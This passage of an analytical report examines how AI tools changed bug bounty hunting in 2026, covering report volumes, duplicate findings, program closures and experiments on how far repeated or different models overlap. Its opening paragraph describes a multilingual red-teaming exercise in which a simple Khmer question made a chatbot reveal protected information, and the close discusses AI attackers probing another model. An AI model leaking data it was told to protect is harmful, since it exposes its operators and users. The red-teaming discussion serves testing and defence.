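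The second round, in January 2026, avoided part of this problem by testing whether AI applications leaked data. Recognising a leak depends much less on cultural judgement than recognising an insult. IMDA reports that over 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) says that what works in English does not always work in regional languages. In one example, a simple question in Khmer immediately got the model to reveal information it was supposed to protect, which any judge would count as a failure.

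## Do AI bug finders add new bugs or repeat one another?

Hunters increasingly search with AI, and many of them use the same few models. The security company Wordfence pays hunters who report flaws in software for WordPress websites. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives the share of finds for which hunters reported using AI, which rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by April 2026. The growing use of AI has brought many more real bugs, but also more duplicates. In experiments, even repeated runs of one model find different bugs, though all the models tend to miss some of the same ones.

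### More real reports and more false ones

Many people see the surge in reports as noise. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and that most were false alarms or low-quality AI findings. HackerOne's figures look better. According to Rice, the valid share held steady at about 25% through the 76% rise in submissions to March 2026, so valid reports must have risen by about 76% too. The share of valid reports that were critical or high in severity rose to 32%, from a usual 26–28%. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers:

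| HackerOne reports | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 26,700 | 46,900 |
| Valid | 6,700 | 11,700 |
| Valid, with critical or high severity | 1,800 | 3,800 |
| Not valid | 20,000 | 35,200 |

Organisations received about 5,000 more valid reports that month than a year earlier, and about 15,000 more that were not valid. So people who complain about noise and people who praise the results can both be right. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, says that signal and noise have both increased tenfold.

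HackerOne's annual totals suggest a smaller increase. Its 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026 were only 9% more than the 84,900 in its *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*. The newer total averages about 7,700 a month, well below the 11,700 implied for March. A surge that began in early 2026 would explain some of the gap. The two figures may also differ in whether they include duplicates, and Rice doesn't say whether his valid reports do. If they do, the number of different bugs rose by less than 76%.

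Fully automated bug hunters have so far found mostly one kind of flaw. Jessica Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that "hackbots" sent HackerOne more than 1,100 submissions in the period its ninth annual report covers. Nearly half were valid, a higher rate than on the platform as a whole, but 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting. Several such bots could split many websites between them without repeating one another, but on the same website they would probably find much the same bugs.

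### Programs that closed and reports that improved

Even a constant share of invalid reports can overwhelm a small team if the total keeps growing. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer tool used on billions of devices, ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards since April 2019. He ended it to discourage fabricated reports. The software company Nextcloud paused its program in April for similar reasons, according to *Computing*.

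Larger companies followed. Apple capped the number of open reports in August after unvalidated AI findings filled its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). The headline of another article suggests that these findings hid at least one valuable report (Leong, 2026, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*). On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

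Curl's experience after it closed its bounty was quite different. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by April reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day. At that rate, curl would receive about one report of a real vulnerability a week, compared with about one a month under the bounty, though some of these may be duplicates.

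When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "the tooling changed" and curl had not. Ending the bounty may also have helped, because people could no longer earn money by guessing. Google was still offering rewards when it froze its program, which might partly explain why it received so many more bad reports.

Better reports don't necessarily save time. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that fabricated reports have remained rare, but that each report still takes hours or days to assess and new findings tend to be less serious. He quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

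### The same bug on the same day

Duplicate reports have become a problem for the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer quoted in Willison (2026), says that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago and 5–10 a day in early 2026. He says that most of the recent reports were correct, but that the list was also getting duplicates every day, for the first time.

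In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*. The project now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several people tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day (Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs*).

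Some of this increase would have happened even if everyone had used different tools. Suppose the kernel has 10,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and each report stays open for four weeks. With 2.5 reports a week, about ten are open at any time, so a new report has a 0.1% chance of repeating one of them. The list would get a duplicate about once every eight years. With seven reports a day, about 196 are open and the chance is 2%, which gives about one duplicate a week.

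Volume alone could therefore make duplicates a regular nuisance for developers who had never seen them before. But it wouldn't produce them every day, and at seven reports a day, two from the same day would match only about once in 16 months. Duplicates often arrive on the same day, which suggests that people are also pointing similar tools at the same code, perhaps soon after a new model comes out. Some flaws are also easier to find than others, which would add to the duplicates even if people used different tools.

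The only figure for the kernel's duplicate rate is an informal one from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who told The Register that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates (*AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*). In the calculation above, a 30% rate would require a pool of only about 650 flaws instead of 10,000. That rate is higher than the 15–21% in the Chromium and Firefox trackers, but no higher than the 30–40% that Cuevas and colleagues gave for bounty submissions in 2022, before the surge. Without figures for the same project before and after AI, we can't tell how much of the 30% comes from shared tools.

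Shared tools can also lead many people to bugs that hardly matter. In November 2026, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to remove a driver that nobody used any more, because AI models kept looking for security bugs in it. He said that removing it would stop everyone's time from being wasted (OpenNET, *Latest Linux kernel releases*, 2026).

Duplicate reports can still be useful. If three hunters with the same tool find a flaw on the same day, an attacker with that tool could probably find it too, so the second and third reports are a reason to fix it quickly.

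### Does one model find the same bugs twice?

Several experiments in 2026 measured how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same task.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-handling library. The scanner looked for code resembling past flaws, and a small OpenAI model then judged each match. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together the scans reported 243 different ones, of which only 56 appeared in all ten. Three scans combined found an average of 76% of the 243, and five found 86%.

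Other experiments checked whether the findings were real. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom* (2026) ran several models twice on the same application and confirmed the flaws the models reported. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive models four attempts each at finding 95 known flaws in eight open-source projects. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran models five times on small pieces of JavaScript and compared the results with those of Snyk's own scanner.

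| Study | Findings | Identical runs | Share that appeared in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The History Is the Detector* | suspected flaws | 10 | 23% |
| *How Much Does the Harness Matter* | confirmed flaws | 2 | 35–83%, depending on the model |
| Simecek and colleagues | known flaws | 4 | 38% |
| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* | flaws Snyk's scanner also found | 5 | 85% |
| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* | other findings | 5 | 14% |

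The rows aren't directly comparable, since a finding is less likely to appear in all of ten runs than in both of two. But they show that a second run of the same model often finds something new. In Simecek and colleagues' study, four attempts found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one attempt did for each model. Two hunters using the same model can therefore find different flaws, unlike the identical solvers in Thompson's critique of the Hong-Page theorem.

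The two rows from Snyk show the risk of counting every new finding as a new bug. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's scanner had also found, it usually found it in every run, but half of its other findings appeared in only one run. Some of these may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but many could be mistakes. If so, extra runs could create more work for the triage team without finding many more bugs. This contrast may be weaker in large programs, where real flaws are harder to find. Simecek and colleagues counted only real flaws, and most of their models' successes still did not appear in every run.

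Repeating a scan doesn't help when every run has the same weakness. The version of Pillow in the first study had 21 flaws that people discovered later. Only five resembled past flaws closely enough to be passed to the model, so more scans would still have missed the other 16.

### Do different models find different bugs?

Using different models should help if they miss different bugs. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that hunters who use the same models will miss the same bugs. As HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague has a commercial interest in the value of human hunters, but the experiments partly support the claim.

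Simecek and colleagues found that one attempt by each of the four best models would catch an expected 68 of the 95 flaws, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model alone. The gain is small, but it came from replacing three of the best model's attempts with weaker models' attempts. Mixing models could also cost less. Twelve attempts split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four attempts cost $128.

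The ten models still found and missed many of the same flaws. When they received a short briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws and all ten missed 11 others. If each model's success were independent of the others', we would expect both numbers to be close to zero. Some flaws were harder for every model, and nine of the 11 that they all missed were in C programs. Changing the instructions made little difference to what the models could find as a group. Forty attempts with the briefing found 84 flaws, and another forty without it added only one.

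The vendor AISLE built this test from flaws that its own AI system had found, so the test leaves out flaws that AI cannot find. AISLE also told the models which files to examine, which made the task easier than a real search. The true number of shared misses could therefore be much larger.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, set a harder task by giving seven models 12 Windows components without source code or any hint about where the flaws were. Each model had to write a program that crashed Windows and explain why it worked. An AI judge reran each crash on fresh machines and merged reports that one small fix would resolve. Human reviewers corrected ten of the judge's 334 verdicts.

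The models made 110 finds that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later, covering 70 different flaws. Of these flaws, 54 had only one finder, and the other 16 had an average of 3.5. Even identical models would seldom overlap if each found only a few of many flaws, so the low overlap may not be strong evidence that the models are different.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the best model, found 46 of the 70 flaws in its first run. Kim and colleagues also ran it another ten times, which allows a rough comparison.

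| Added to Sol's first run | Text the models produced, in tokens | Cost | New flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each of six other models | 216 million | $21,700 | 24 |
| Ten more runs of Sol | 240 million | $27,500 | at least 79 |

Running the best model, Sol, ten more times found more than three times as many new flaws as adding the other six models. Variety may still have helped, because eight of those ten runs gave Sol different analysis tools or took some away. But Sol was also much better than most of the other models. In the main comparison, it found 116 flaws, including ones that no longer worked on the newer version, while the next best model found 56 and the weakest found four. In Simecek and colleagues' test, the four best models were closer in ability, and mixing them did slightly better than repeating the best.

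The study also found that models often examined faulty code without recognising the flaw. For 77 of the 110 finds, another model had already examined the faulty function by the same point in its own search but never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six other models looked at the function early on, but only GLM 5.3 found the flaw, much later.

Low agreement between tools is harder to interpret when nobody has checked the findings. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports a comparison by Contrast Security in which AI tools agreed on only 5% of what they flagged. Using several tools is much better than using one if the findings are real, but if most are false, an organisation that bought several would mainly have more triage to do.

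### Do models find what everyone else finds?

The models in the Windows study found many bugs that others hadn't, but missed most of the ones Microsoft fixed after releasing the version they searched. Kim and colleagues identified 228 fixes from the nine months after that release. The seven models had found flaws covered by only 58 of them, about a quarter. They had also found the 70 flaws that still worked after all those fixes.

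The fish-in-a-lake method gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both the models and Microsoft missed. The models found a quarter of the flaws Microsoft fixed. If they also found a quarter of all the flaws, their 128 different flaws imply a total of about 500. The models' finds and Microsoft's fixes account for about 300 of these, leaving about 200. The true number could be much higher if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. It could also be lower, because Microsoft may already know of some of the 70 flaws that the models found but it hasn't fixed, and consider them too minor to fix. In that case, the real overlap is larger than the fixes show.

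The models also tended to find flaws in the same components. Three components that read disk images accounted for 40% of Microsoft's fixes but 75% of the models' finds. The part of Windows that handles windows and menus accounted for 21% of the fixes but only 2% of the finds. An eighth similar model would probably find more flaws in the disk software and few elsewhere. A hunter who specialised in windows and menus might add more new flaws, even with fewer past finds.

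These figures can't show what people find without AI. Some of the 228 fixes probably came from other AI tools, and Microsoft's own staff may have found others.

### When do many AI searchers act as one?

The detection model can explain why the two experiments favoured different strategies. Suppose that previous runs have used model A, which has a chance *a*<sub>*j*</sub> of finding bug *j*, and that the next run uses model B, which has a chance *b*<sub>*j*</sub>. After *n* runs of A, the expected number of new bugs from B is:

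new bugs = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub> × (1 − *a*<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

B adds most if it is good at finding the bugs that A tends to miss. Suppose that A has a 20% chance of finding each of 50 bugs and no chance with any others. B can also find 50 bugs, but only 25 of them are the same. The next run would then add:

| Next run | After one run of A | After ten runs of A |
|---|---|---|
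| A again | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| B, with a 20% chance for each of its bugs | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| B, with a 4% chance for each of its bugs | 1.8 | 1.1 |

At first, running model A again adds almost as many new bugs as switching to an equally strong model, because A's finds vary by chance from run to run. After ten runs, A has found nearly every bug it can, and switching adds five times as many new bugs as running A again. Switching to a much weaker model is a poor choice early on and becomes competitive only once A has little left to find.

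A crowd of hunters who all give one model the same instructions resembles repeated runs of A. The first few act as separate searchers, but a larger crowd acts more like a single searcher. An organisation could do these runs itself, without paying bounties or checking reports from dozens of people. Hunters add more if they use another strong model, give it better tools, or know where to point it, as Calif's experts did with PHP. Rice says skilled hunters already work this way, each building their own system around the models, but HackerOne has not published figures on how much their finds overlap.

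Curl's experience suggests that outside bug finders remain useful even when an organisation runs its own AI tools. According to Stenberg's slides, the project added AI tools to check its code, yet reports kept coming at the same rate and their quality remained high. The outsiders may have used better models or made many more runs. Changes to curl's code could also have added new bugs, although Stenberg stresses that the bugs people were finding in 2026 already existed.

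A team that uses AI to attack another AI model could measure the overlap directly. It would record the failures each run finds, group those with the same cause, and compare another run of the first attacker with an initial run of a different one. If both add about the same number of new failures, the team can keep using the cheaper attacker. If only the second attacker finds new failures, the target still has weaknesses that more runs of the first would find slowly, if at all.
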